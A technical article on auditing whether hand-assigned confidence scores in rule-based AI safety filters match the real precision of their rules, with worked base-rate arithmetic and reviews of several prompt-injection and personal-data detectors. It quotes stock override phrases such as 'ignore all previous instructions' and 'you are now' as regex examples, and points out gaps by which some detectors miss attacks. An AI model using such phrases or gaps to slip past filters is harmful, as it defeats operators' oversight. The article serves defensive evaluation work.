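# Auditing and calibrating hand-assigned confidence scores in rule-based AI safety filters

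## What a confidence score claims, and when the claim is true

A safety filter, or guardrail, is software that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs and can flag, block or redact them. Many filters consist partly or wholly of rules, which are hand-written tests such as a text pattern, a word list or a checksum on an identity number. Engineers often give a rule a confidence score from 0 to 1 for how likely the rule is to be right when it fires. The score is hand-assigned if a person chose it instead of fitting it to data.

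A typical rule targets prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI system will read, so that the system follows the attacker and not its operator. An engineer might write this pattern against it:

`ignore\s+(all\s+)?(previous|prior)\s+instructions`

This is a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings. The `\s+` matches any run of spaces and the question mark makes "all" optional, so the pattern matches both "ignore all previous instructions" and "ignore prior instructions". It misses "forget everything above". It also matches a student's harmless question about why attackers write "ignore all previous instructions".

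Such rules are known to handle new phrasings poorly, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails, reports that learned classifiers do better. Rules are still used alongside classifiers because they are fast, cheap and readable. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) timed 75 hand-written patterns at under a millisecond per message, against a median of 49 milliseconds for Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026), a filter that calls a language model took over a second and cost $12.50 per 1,000 queries. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to AI models, offers its pattern filter for free. An engineer can also read a pattern and see exactly why it fired. The inspected text cannot give a pattern new instructions, as it can a language model, which is one reason Corll wants simple, fixed tests in the first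 layer.

A hit is one occasion on which a rule fires. Precision is the share of a rule's hits that are real cases of what the rule is meant to detect, and recall is the share of real cases on which it fires. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items on which it fires. The base rate is the share of all items that are real cases. People often confuse precision with the false positive rate because both concern false alarms, but precision compares false alarms with hits, while the false positive rate compares them with harmless items. When there are millions of harmless items, a rule can have a tiny false positive rate and still have very low precision.

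### Confidence, severity and threshold

Confidence is how likely a hit is to be real, and severity is how bad a real hit would be. The threshold is the score at or above which the filter acts, and somebody has to choose it by weighing the consequences.

Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, separates confidence from severity using the examples "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might find the second more severe. The Gemini interface blocks on probability alone. Google's *Safety and content filters*, for its enterprise platform, describes separate scores for the two. The filter blocked a sample response with a probability score of 0.954 and a severity score of 0.434. The customer sets the blocking threshold separately.

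Hand-written rules can also keep threat level separate from confidence. Microsoft documents a prompt-injection detector that covers seven attack types, each with its own threat level and confidence score. If the detector has an internal error, it returns the threat level "critical". This is a cautious design, but in that case the label only serves to stop the message and gives no information about how severe it is.

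A confidence score should estimate how often a rule is right, but someone who fills in all the numbers can easily base it on something else. An engineer might give a leaked-password rule 0.95 because a leaked password would be a disaster, but that is a reason for a high severity score. Or the engineer might pick 0.85 because the filter blocks at 0.8 and they want the rule to block.

Some learned systems also use hand-assigned scores. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a filter for Singapore's public-service chatbots in which a language model gives a verdict and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. The team maps the six combinations of verdict and confidence to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 so that its users can set thresholds. The even spacing gives no reason to expect that 80% of the messages scored 0.8 are attacks.

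### Calibration and discrimination

Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so about 90% of the hits scored 0.9 are real. Discrimination is how well the scores separate real cases from harmless ones, regardless of their numerical values. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring has an AUROC of 0.5.

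The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is computed by sorting hits into groups with similar scores and finding, for each group, the absolute difference between the average score and the share of hits that are real. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by group size.

The two qualities can come apart completely. Here are two invented filters, each with ten hits, five of them real:

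| | Scores of the 5 real hits | Scores of the 5 harmless hits | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | all 0.95 | all 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Filter B | all 0.5 | all 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Filter A ranks perfectly. Its group at 0.95 is nearly right, since all five hits are real, but its group at 0.85 contains no real case at all, so the ECE is half of 0.05 plus half of 0.85. Filter B is perfectly calibrated and useless for telling one hit from another. (The Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome, registers both qualities at once.)

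Filter A would make no errors with a threshold of 0.9, but with a threshold of 0.8 it would block all five harmless messages. Both thresholds look equally reasonable to someone who has seen only the scores. Poor calibration can also cause a filter to miss attacks. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that a badly calibrated classifier may rank attacks correctly and still leave many of them below a cautious threshold.

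When a rule has one fixed score, all its hits fall in one group, so the score is calibrated exactly when it equals the rule's precision. An auditor then makes one comparison per rule, provided someone has specified which messages to measure precision on.

That proviso matters even for learned classifiers that test well. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found a lowest average ECE of 14.4% among the guard models it tested on prompts, mostly because the models were overconfident. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector that did far better on held-out data like its training data, with an ECE of about 1.1% and an AUROC of 0.998. They then gave it 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security or resemble instructions. In the run whose scores they describe, the detector gave 32% of these prompts an attack probability of 0.9 or more.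 None of the prompts was an attack, so the same detector was very badly calibrated on this set.

### Precision from recall, false positives and the base rate

Bayes' rule shows where the dependence on the messages comes from. It gives the probability that a hit is real:

P(real | hit) = P(hit | real) × P(real) / P(hit)

The left-hand side is precision. On the right, P(hit | real) is recall and P(real) is the base rate. A rule can fire on a real case or on a harmless item, so P(hit) is the sum of those two possibilities. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

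precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Take an invented rule that catches 30% of attacks and fires on 0.1% of harmless messages. In a million messages it does this:

| Share of messages that are attacks | Attacks | Real hits | False hits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 500,000 | 150,000 | 500 | 99.7% |
| One in 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 999 | 23% |
| One in 10,000 | 100 | 30 | 1,000 | 2.9% |

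The pattern and its error rates are the same in every row. An engineer who tested the rule on half attacks and half harmless messages could honestly give it a score of 0.99, but on a stream where one message in 1,000 is an attack, three out of four hits would be harmless messages.

For quick checks, the same formula can be written in odds. The odds that a hit is real are the odds of an attack before the rule fired, *b* / (1 − *b*), multiplied by *r* / *f*. For this rule *r* / *f* is 300, so at one attack in 1,000 messages the odds are 300 to 999. A score of 0.9 requires odds of 9 to 1. In a million messages, the rule makes 300 real hits, so it could make only about 33 false ones among the 999,000 harmless messages, or about one in 30,000. The engineer would have to cut false hits by a factor of about thirty without losing any of the attacks the rule now catches. Alternatively, 0.9 would be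 correct for the unchanged rule in a stream where about one message in 34 is an attack.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to a hypothetical small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusive record and fires on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. Shire and Kim did a similar calculation for today's detectors. The precision of their best one is 89% when one prompt in ten is an attack, 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports how many injections a detector catches at a false positive rate of 1%, because harmless inputs far outnumber injected ones in use. But if one input in 1,000 is an injection, even a detector that catches every injection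 at that rate is right in only 9% of its alarms.

These precisions are calculated, but *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) reports measured ones, from financial markets rather than AI filters. A fixed rule flagged jumps in a share-index future as signs of an official economic announcement, and the official calendar showed which flags were correct. On days when the US central bank had announced a decision, precision was 100%. On first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had an announcement, it was 91%. On a wider set of business days, about one in ten of which had an announcement, it was 18%. The formula predicted 17.7% for this wider set, whereas averaging the first two results would have predicted about 95%.

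It also lets a reader use a published precision to estimate precision on other traffic. Le and colleagues tested their production model on 929 prompts, 17% of them attacks, and measured a precision of 82% and a recall of 87%. Those figures imply about 30 false alarms among 770 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 3.9%. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, precision would drop to about 2%. That estimate is probably too low, because the team deliberately included harmless prompts that look like attacks, and ordinary traffic should contain fewer of them.

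Precision depends on the kind of harmless message as well as the base rate, because some kinds cause more false positives than others. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) held attacks at 2% and varied only the harmless cases. One detector's precision was 11.7% with ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% with ones chosen to be difficult.

Hand-written rules show the effect clearly. Shire and Kim tested a set of keywords and regular expressions on 3,918 prompts, about half of them attacks. The rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks but made no false hits, so their precision was 100%. On 1,472 harmless security-related prompts, the same rules fired on 23%. If they also caught 3.5% of attacks among such prompts, a hit would make an attack less likely than before the rule fired. The 100% precision on the test prompts is also weak evidence of how precise the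 rules would be where attacks are rare. A rule set that fires on one harmless prompt in 1,000 would have about a one-in-six chance of making no false hits on the roughly 1,850 harmless prompts in that test. If it caught 3.5% of attacks, its precision would be about 3% where one prompt in 1,000 is an attack.

### What depends on the number

A fixed score on a rule is a claim about particular traffic, with a certain share of attacks and a certain mix of harmless messages. A score that is correct for a test set may be wrong for a customer help desk. It can also become wrong even if the rule doesn't change, when the filter moves to another product or attackers lose interest.

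An overstated score affects blocking most directly. Suppose the invented rule carries a score of 0.9 and the filter blocks at 0.8. At one attack in 1,000, it blocks 300 attacks and 999 harmless messages in every million. The operator might accept that if a missed attack is harmful enough, but the score would lead them to believe that one block in ten is a mistake, when more than three in four are. Precision also depends on where the operator places the check. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against faked voices and video, gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of genuine interactions. Its precision is 8.3% at one attack in 1,000 and 47.6% at one in 100, so checking only high-value moments, such as large transfers, can greatly raise precision if attacks are more common there.

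For human review, the score determines how much work people expect and which cases reach them. A team that trusted the 0.9 score would expect about 130 false alarms among the rule's 1,299 hits per million messages, but would get 999. Axelsson thought that a security officer faced with mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, including real ones. Many designs send only uncertain cases to people, say those scored between 0.4 and 0.8. If a hit has a 23% chance of being real but is scored 0.9, such a filter blocks it without human review.

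Errors also spread when a filter combines rules. Suppose a second rule has a score of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. A filter that reports the highest score among the rules that fired will rank the first rule's hits, which are right 23% of the time, above the second's. Even correct scores for each rule don't determine how likely an attack is when two rules fire together. Suppose two rules each have 23% precision when one message in 1,000 is an attack. If they fire independently of each other among attacks and among harmless messages, they are right about 99% of the time when both fire. If both fire on the same quoted phrases, the second hit adds almost no information and the figure stays near 23%.

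## Taking stock of the scores in a filter

Comparing a filter's scores with its precision requires a list of the scores, which are often spread over several files. The list should also include the thresholds, weights, caps, and bonuses for nearby words that change the scores before the filter makes a decision.

For each number, the auditor records where it came from, how the code uses it, and what would have to be true for it to be right. For a rule with a score of 0.9, that condition might be "90% of this rule's hits in our traffic are attacks". If nobody can state such a condition, the number isn't a probability and there is nothing to calibrate it against.

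### One row of the list

The row below is for a pattern in the Agent Governance Toolkit. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* announced the toolkit in April 2026 as open-source security software for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools. The help desk is invented.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Number and location | 0.9, direct-override attacks, `prompt_injection.py`, with the version |
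| Kind of number | Confidence score (others: threshold, weight, bonus, floor, cap) |
| What triggers it | `you\s+are\s+now` |
| Origin | Not stated |
| What the code does with it | Compares it with 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the sensitivity setting |
| What counts as a real case | A message that tries to override the agent's instructions |
| Traffic | Customer messages to an airline help desk |
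| Testable sentence | "Of the customer messages that match this pattern, 90% try to override the agent's instructions." |
| Room to move | At the default setting, any score from 0.5 to 1 gives the same decisions |
| Testing so far | None stated for this score |

The origin might be a measurement, a paper, another project's code, an engineer's judgement or a coding assistant's suggestion. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry. "Room to move" is how far the number could change without changing any decision, which shows the auditor how much the number's accuracy matters.

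Each pattern needs its own row, even if several share a score, because their precisions could easily be very different. The toolkit gives 0.9 to both "ignore all previous instructions" and "you are now", but the second also matches harmless text that a customer may paste in, such as "you are now checked in for your flight".

A threshold needs a different kind of statement, such as "we would rather block a message with this score than let it through". This is partly a preference, so data alone can't show whether it is right.

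### Scores that always pass the threshold

Microsoft's *Prompt Injection Detection & Input Security*, the tutorial for the toolkit's detector, lists one fixed confidence for each attack type, except encoding attacks, which have two. The operator picks one of three sensitivity settings, which require a confidence of at least 0.3 (strict), 0.5 (balanced) or 0.7 (permissive). Each setting also has a minimum threat level, "low" for strict and balanced and "high" for permissive.

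| Attack type | Confidence | Threat level | Strict | Balanced | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0.9 | High | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Delimiter attack | 0.7 | Medium | Flags | Flags | Ignores |
| Role play | 0.85 | High | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Context manipulation | 0.8 | Medium | Flags | Flags | Ignores |
| Encoding attack | 0.8–0.85 | High | Flags | Flags | Flags |
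| Canary leak | 0.95 | Critical | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Multi-turn escalation | 0.75 | Medium | Flags | Flags | Ignores |

The last three columns follow from the documented numbers. No score is below 0.7, so the confidence threshold never rejects a built-in attack type. The permissive setting ignores three types only because their threat level is medium. For example, it ignores context manipulation but flags encoding attacks that have the same score, 0.8.

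Microsoft recommends strict for finance, healthcare and government, and says it catches more borderline inputs. If the code matches the tutorial, a bank that moved from balanced to strict would see no change for the built-in types. Custom patterns might behave differently, since the tutorial doesn't give their scores.

The code may not match the tutorial. Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), a self-assessment against a standard list of security risks, cites the detector's source file by line number and gives canary leaks a confidence of 1.0, while the tutorial gives 0.95. (A canary is a made-up string that an operator plants in an agent's hidden instructions, so that its appearance elsewhere reveals a leak.) Both values pass at every setting, so the difference changes no decision. Still, an auditor should copy the numbers from the code of the installed version, then run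 the tutorial's example messages at all three settings and compare the results.

The auditor should also check that the detector runs. According to the self-assessment, none of the adapters that connect version 1.1.0 of the toolkit to agent frameworks calls the detector before an agent acts. An operator who relies on those adapters alone gets no protection from these patterns, whatever their scores. A separate scanner does run the detector on the descriptions of tools that an agent can call. The share of attacks differs between tool descriptions and customer messages, so a score used for both needs a row for each.

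### What a score would mean as a frequency

LLMTrace, an open-source security library, assigns a score to each pattern in its code. "Ignore previous instructions" scores 0.9, "this is an emergency" 0.7, and "you are the best" 0.65. The order is plausible, but the values are much less plausible for ordinary conversation, where people write "you are the best" to say thank you.

A score of 0.65 requires 65 attacks for every 35 harmless messages that match. To see what that involves, take an invented stream of a million messages with 1,000 attacks, and guess how many harmless messages contain each phrase:

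| Phrase | Score | Harmless messages with the phrase (invented) | Attacks that must contain it for the score to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 0.9 | 20 | 180 |
| "This is an emergency" | 0.7 | 300 | 700 |
| "You are the best" | 0.65 | 200 | 371 |

The first row is plausible. The second is right only if 70% of all attackers claim an emergency. The last column adds up to 1,251, more than all the attacks in the stream, so the three scores could all be right only if many attacks used more than one of the phrases. An auditor can do this arithmetic before labelling any messages, and it is often enough to show which scores are badly off.

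Some of LLMTrace's higher scores look worse. One pattern with a score of 0.85 matches "forget" followed by "the", "your", "all" or "everything", so it fires on "don't forget the attachment". Another pattern with the same score matches "you are really", so it fires on "you are really helpful". Both score higher than "people will die", at 0.75. A pattern for bribes, at 0.7, matches "did the shop give you $5 back?".

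It can also be unclear what these rules are supposed to detect. LLMTrace labels a hit on "this is an emergency" as `is_urgent` and a hit on "you are the best" as `is_incentive`, while "ignore previous instructions" gets the label `prompt_injection`. The urgency rule's 0.7 is probably too low if it means that 70% of the matching messages express urgency, and probably far too high if it means that 70% are attacks. The pattern appears in the code under the comment "Urgency attacks", which suggests the second meaning but doesn't confirm it. The auditor can ask the developers or trace what the code does with a hit. If a hit can get a message blocked, the auditor should test the rule against attacks.

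Different projects can also give the same phrase different scores. "You are now" gets 0.9 in Microsoft's toolkit and 0.85 in LLMTrace. A pattern has only one precision on a given stream of messages, so at most one of these scores could be exactly right for that stream.

### Adjustments after a match

Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, can change a score after a pattern has matched. Microsoft's *Leveraging context words* builds an example rule for US zip codes and gives it a score of 0.01 because it matches any string of five digits. In "My zip code is 90210", the word "zip" is near the number, so Presidio adds a bonus of 0.35 to get 0.36, then raises the score to 0.4, the minimum for matches with context. If the operator raises the bonus to 0.45, the score is 0.46 and the minimum has no effect.

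This rule needs two testable statements: "1% of five-digit strings without a context word are zip codes" and "40% of those near a context word are zip codes". Either percentage could be too high or too low. In a file of postal addresses, most five-digit strings may well be zip codes, so a score of 0.01 would be far too low. The context word is less helpful in "the zip archive contains 12045 files", where "zip" appears near a number that isn't a zip code.

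The floor discards information, since every starting score from 0 to 0.05 ends up at 0.4. Adding a fixed amount also makes the same word count as stronger evidence for some rules than for others. Going from 0.01 to 0.4 multiplies the odds by 66, while going from 0.5 to 0.85 multiplies them by less than 6. Either increase may be right for some rules, but a single bonus of 0.35 can't have been fitted to all of them. Presidio also accepts context from outside the text, such as a column name. A column headed "zip" raises the example score to the same 0.4, although a column heading is surely better evidence than a nearby word in a sentence.

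Presidio's highest confidence score comes from checksums. A checksum is a calculation on a number's digits that catches most typing errors. Lightrun's *Mismatched scores returned from AnalyzerEngine* reproduces a 2022 bug report about the sentence "You can call my phone 907-882-3534". Presidio scored the number 0.75 as a phone number and 1.0 as a UK National Health Service (NHS) number.

The phone number passes the NHS checksum by chance. Multiplying its first nine digits by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 2 and adding the products gives 293. Dividing 293 by 11 leaves a remainder of 7, and 11 minus 7 is 4, which is the last digit. About one random ten-digit string in eleven passes this test. If a US company's messages contained 11,000 different phone numbers and no NHS numbers, the rule would flag about 1,000 of them as NHS numbers with a score of 1.0, and its precision would be zero.

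A Presidio maintainer explained in the thread that a match that passes a checksum gets 1.0 because a checksum is "a pretty strong guarantee", but accepted that a phone number could pass another type's checksum. The maintainer suggested making the value configurable. The user who agreed to update the documentation pointed out that, as a side effect, context words cannot change a score that has already reached the maximum.

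Payment cards normally use the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and requires the sum of all the digits to be divisible by 10. Whatever the other digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits works, so one random string in ten passes. If every real card number also passes, a pass multiplies the odds by ten:

| Share of matching digit strings that are real card numbers | Share after a passed checksum |
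|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 9% |

A checksum is therefore good evidence, but a score of 1.0 would be right only if no false matches remained. In the bug report, the NHS hit also had a score of 1.0 in the result but 0.5 in the accompanying explanation, which kept the pattern's original score. An auditor who exported the explanation's score would test a number that the filter doesn't act on.

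### Totals that are not probabilities

Other filters compute a score from several patterns. Open-mcp-guardrails' *promptInjection* documentation describes a filter on AI agents' tool calls that gives each pattern a weight. The filter acts when the weights of the matching patterns add up to more than a threshold (0.7 by default). The weights are 0.3 to 0.5 for phrases such as "pretend to be", 0.5 for mentions of encodings such as "base64 decode", and 0.8 to 0.9 for text that imitates chat formatting.

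The harmless request "pretend to be a teacher and show me how to base64 decode a string" matches two patterns whose scores add up to between 0.8 and 1.0, so the filter acts. An attack that matched two stronger patterns could score 1.7, but a probability can't exceed 1. Capping the total at 1 wouldn't help. Suppose half the messages in a test set are attacks, and each of two rules is right half the time when it fires. Neither rule provides any evidence, because the messages it flags are no more likely to be attacks than the others. But their scores of 0.5 add up to 1.0, or certainty. Adding weights can be valid if they are logarithms of *r* / *f*, the ratio of recall to false positive rate, and the rules fire independently, but the documentation gives no sign that these weights are such logarithms.

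Filters also differ in how they compare a score with the threshold. Some jailbreak patterns, which look for attempts to remove a model's restrictions, have a weight of exactly 0.7. The documentation says the total must *exceed* the threshold, so such a pattern wouldn't trigger the filter alone at the default setting. At the "lenient" setting of 0.9, no single pattern would. ai-tool-guard's *Injection Detection* describes a similar check that acts *at or above* its threshold, and calls the number a suspicion score, which doesn't imply a frequency. The direction of the threshold can also be unclear. In open-mcp-guardrails a lower threshold is stricter, while the code comments in Kerb, a library with a similar detector, describe a threshold for which higher means "more strict". Running one borderline message at several settings shows whether a score equal to the threshold triggers the filter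 and which direction is stricter.

Firmis, which scans the code and configuration files of AI agents, has 209 rules, each made up of one or more patterns with weights from 0 to 100. Firmis' *Detection Engine* defines a rule's confidence as the larger of two quantities:

1. the highest weight among the patterns that matched
2. the share of the rule's patterns that matched, multiplied by their average weight

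The second quantity can never exceed the first, because an average can't be higher than the highest value in it and the share can't be more than 1. The confidence is therefore always the highest weight. By Firmis's own formula, a rule can never fire if its threshold is above its highest weight, although Firmis says that rules with low weights and a high threshold need several patterns to occur together. With three patterns of weight 60 and a threshold of 70, the confidence is 60 whether one pattern matches or all three do.

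One of Firmis' worked examples has the same problem. It combines a network request with weight 35 and access to environment variables with weight 40 into a confidence of about 37, but the formula gives 40. Neither value reaches that rule's threshold of 70, so the outcome doesn't change. The code may differ from its description, which is another reason to run it.

For all rules except those for leaked secrets, Firmis also multiplies confidence by 0.15 in `.md` and `.txt` files, because documentation often describes attacks without containing any. Since no weight exceeds 100, the confidence of these rules can't exceed 15 in such files, and a rule with a threshold of 50 can't fire. But developers often keep instructions for AI agents in `.md` files, and Firmis' example rule for instructions hidden with invisible characters, as documented, couldn't fire there.

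According to its documentation, another guard, *Injection Detection*, uses a compromise. The guard starts from the highest weight, adds 0.02 for each additional pattern and 0.03 for each additional category of attack, and caps the total at 1. A second pattern in a new category therefore adds 0.05, whether it is nearly conclusive or matches the same quoted words as the first. If the first pattern has a weight of 0.95, the second raises the score to 1, which represents certainty.

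### What the projects say about origin and testing

None of these projects ties the scores above to a dataset, either in its documentation or in the code comments next to the scores. Presidio comes closest to explaining its numbers, with a reason for 0.01 and another for 1.0. Microsoft's *Recognizers Development* advises people who write new Presidio rules to note how they tested a rule's accuracy and on which datasets, and refers them to a separate repository of evaluation tools. An auditor should look for those notes first, but they only cover whether the rule finds the right things. A rule can do well on that test even if its score is far from its precision.

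LLMTrace flags repetition when a word or phrase occurs at least three times, and its developers cite a paper's sensitivity analysis for that limit in a comment. The confidence scores have no such comment. The library also includes a threshold calibrator and a monitor for false positive rates. Choosing a threshold to reach a target false positive rate is useful, but it wouldn't make a score of 0.7 mean a 70% chance that the detection is correct.

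Open-mcp-guardrails documents its weights but doesn't explain where they came from or report any test of them. Firmis says its scoring keeps false positives low on real code, but gives no figures.

Microsoft describes other tests of its toolkit, but none of them check the confidence scores. The tutorial includes an evaluator that runs eight built-in attacks and reports the share that got through as a "risk score". It includes no harmless messages, so a filter that blocked every message would get a perfect result. For the self-assessment, Microsoft tried to bypass each defence, which also tests for missed attacks but not false alarms. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives a published benchmark of under 0.1 milliseconds, which measures the speed of the policy engine, and lists "probabilistic guardrails" among the things the toolkit is not. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration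 Guide* covers a different number, a trust score from 0 to 1,000 for each agent.

The toolkit's log records a hash of each message instead of the text. A hash is a fixed-length code from which nobody can recover the original message, so an auditor who wants to check hits has to arrange for the messages to be kept elsewhere.

If the documentation doesn't explain how the scores were chosen, their values may help show whether they were measured. The first 25 injection patterns in LLMTrace use only the seven multiples of 0.05 from 0.65 to 0.95. Measured precisions would rarely all fall on such multiples unless someone had rounded them. The version history can show who added a score and when, and that person may remember why they chose it. It can also show that someone later widened the pattern without changing the score, in which case a score that was once right may now be wrong.

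### How to tell what the code uses a score for

A score can serve as a probability, a rank, a tie-breaker or an on-off switch. The auditor can usually tell which by searching the code for every place that reads the score, and then checking which changes make no difference:

| Use | What the code does | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| On-off switch | Only compares the score with a threshold | Any that leave it on the same side |
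| Tie-breaker | Reads the score only when rules compete for the same text | Any that leave the same winner |
| Rank | Sorts hits, or keeps the highest-scoring ones | Any that preserve the order |
| Probability | Uses the value to calculate expected errors or costs, or shows it as a percentage | None |

In the Presidio phone number example, two rules matched the same digits, with scores of 1.0 and 0.75. A redaction step that keeps only the higher-scoring match will label the phone number as an NHS number. It would do the same if the scores were 0.8 and 0.75, because a tie-breaker depends only on which score is higher.

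If the code is hard to follow, the auditor can run a saved set of messages through the filter, square every score and threshold, and run the same messages again. Squaring numbers between 0 and 1 preserves their order, so the results stay the same if the filter uses the scores only as switches, as tie-breakers or for ranking. If a decision changes, the code is doing arithmetic with the values. In open-mcp-guardrails, weights of 0.5 and 0.3 add up to 0.8 and pass the threshold of 0.7. Their squares add up to 0.34, which is below the squared threshold of 0.49. The sizes of these weights matter, but the filter uses them as points towards a total, not as probabilities.

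How a score is used determines what the auditor has to test. If it works as a switch, the auditor tests whether the rule is precise enough to justify what the filter does when the rule fires. If it is used for ranking, rules with higher scores have to be right more often. If it is used as a probability, it has to match the rule's precision. One score can have several uses, some of them outside the detector. In Microsoft's toolkit, the built-in scores work as switches that are always on, but the tutorial's sample code also prints the confidence as a percentage in the message that explains a block. Anyone who reads "90%" there will take it for a probability, so an operator who copies that code needs to test the score as one.

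## What has been measured so far

No published study appears to have compared the hand-assigned confidence scores of an AI safety filter with the measured precision of its rules, so nobody has shown whether such scores are calibrated. Results from related fields give some idea of how far off an untested score might be.

### Tests of a rule's stated confidence

The nearest test comes from Amazon Web Services. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rules to detect web requests that exploit known software flaws. For each candidate rule, a language model estimates the probability that the rule misses some attacks and the probability that it targets something merely correlated with the flaw. The system subtracts each probability from 1 and multiplies the results to get a confidence score.

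To check the scores, the team looked up the internet addresses whose traffic matched each rule. A rule passed if more than 70% of those addresses had a record of malicious activity. On 100 examples, the scores had an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.17, so they ranked the rules usefully but were off by 17 percentage points on average. This test only partly fits an audit of hand-assigned scores, because a model chose the scores. Also, a calibrated score of 0.9 would mean that 90% of rules with that score pass the 70% bar, not that 90% of a rule's hits are attacks.

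*RCProb* (2026) makes the right comparison, between the probability a rule states and its precision on new data, but for rules that software extracted from trained models. For one extraction method, applied to random forests, the average gap depended heavily on how many new cases a rule covered:

| New cases the rule covered | Stated probability minus precision |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | 19 points |
| 10–29 | 6 points |
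| 30–99 | 3 points |
| 100 or more | 0.5 points |

Almost three quarters of these rules had a stated probability of exactly 1. About 39% of all the rules covered no new cases, so they could not be tested. An engineer who tries a pattern on five attacks, sees five correct hits and writes 0.95 is relying on equally little data.

Code scanners, which search programs for likely bugs and security holes, have labelled their findings by confidence for years. Bandit, a scanner for Python, rates each finding low, medium or high for severity and again for confidence. *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI* (2021) ran Bandit on Python's main public package collection and took both ratings "for granted", so that others could replicate the results. In 2019 a user asked on a Python mailing list how Bandit defines the two ratings. Luke Hinds, of the software company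 Red Hat, replied with a link to a risk-rating guide from OWASP, a non-profit for software security. The linked step explains how to determine severity but not confidence.

In *Which Warnings Should I Fix First?*, Kim and Ernst (2007) tested the priorities that three scanners gave their warnings in three Java programs. They counted a warning as important if a later bug fix removed it. By that measure, 6%, 9% and 9% of all warnings in the three programs were important. Choosing high-priority warnings gave a precision of at most 3%, 12% and 8%, so the priorities hardly helped. When Kim and Ernst ranked warnings by how often past bug fixes had removed warnings of the same kind, precision rose to 17%, 25% and 67%. The scanners' priorities don't state a probability, so the study can test how well they rank warnings but not how well they are calibrated.

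Other studies measured the precision of scanners without testing their labels. *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools* (2021) found precisions from 18% to 57% for most tools and 86% for Checkstyle, whose warnings mostly concern documentation. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, examined the ten noisiest Java rules of the scanner CodeQL, which made 19,456 false alarms on 167 program versions with known flaws. They first counted an alarm as false if it didn't point to the known flaw. This could have mislabelled alarms about other real flaws, but a manual review of 500 of the supposed false alarms found a reason why each was false. Because they picked the rules with the most false alarms, the result doesn't describe CodeQL as a whole.

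### Rules for personal data

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, did the kind of counting that a test of confidence scores requires, although their rules carry no scores. They wrote patterns for four types of personal data, ran them on the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and checked 250 hits of each type by hand. Dividing their estimates of real cases by the number of hits gives the precision:

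| Type | Hits | Estimated real cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US phone numbers | 1.3 million | 280,000 | 22% |
| US phone numbers with +1 | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

With 250 hits per type, each percentage could easily be off by five points or more. Even so, a score of 0.8 for all four rules would be about right for email addresses but almost 60 points too high for phone numbers.

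The phone rules check that the area code exists and reject numbers that appear near signs of a part number or an ISBN. But ten-digit numbers are common in text, and some look like phone numbers by chance. For example, 2147483647, the largest value of a common integer type in programming, starts with a Dallas area code. An older set of patterns that the team also checked had near-zero precision for phone numbers.

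Presidio's precision also varies by data type. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports perfect precision for email addresses on two datasets but many false positives for dates.

It varies even more with the text:

- Stantchev (2026), in *Hardening x402*, measured 97% on 2,000 synthetic payment records, using a threshold of 0.5.
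- *Mind the Gap* (2026) found 76% and 74% on two test sets.
- *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found 25% and 23% for two versions of Presidio on tutoring text, where it often mistook mathematical notation for personal data.

These figures cover the whole tool, including a language model that recognises names, and the studies differ in what they count as a match. They still show why one set of built-in scores is unlikely to suit every kind of text. Stantchev built the payment records from templates, so they probably contain few of the stray numbers that cause false hits elsewhere. But precision doesn't always change with the text. It barely moved between the two test sets in *Mind the Gap*, although recall fell from 89% to 78%.

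Stantchev describes Presidio's scores as "heuristic weights" and says they are not probabilities in the statistical sense, but this description is not a test of the scores.

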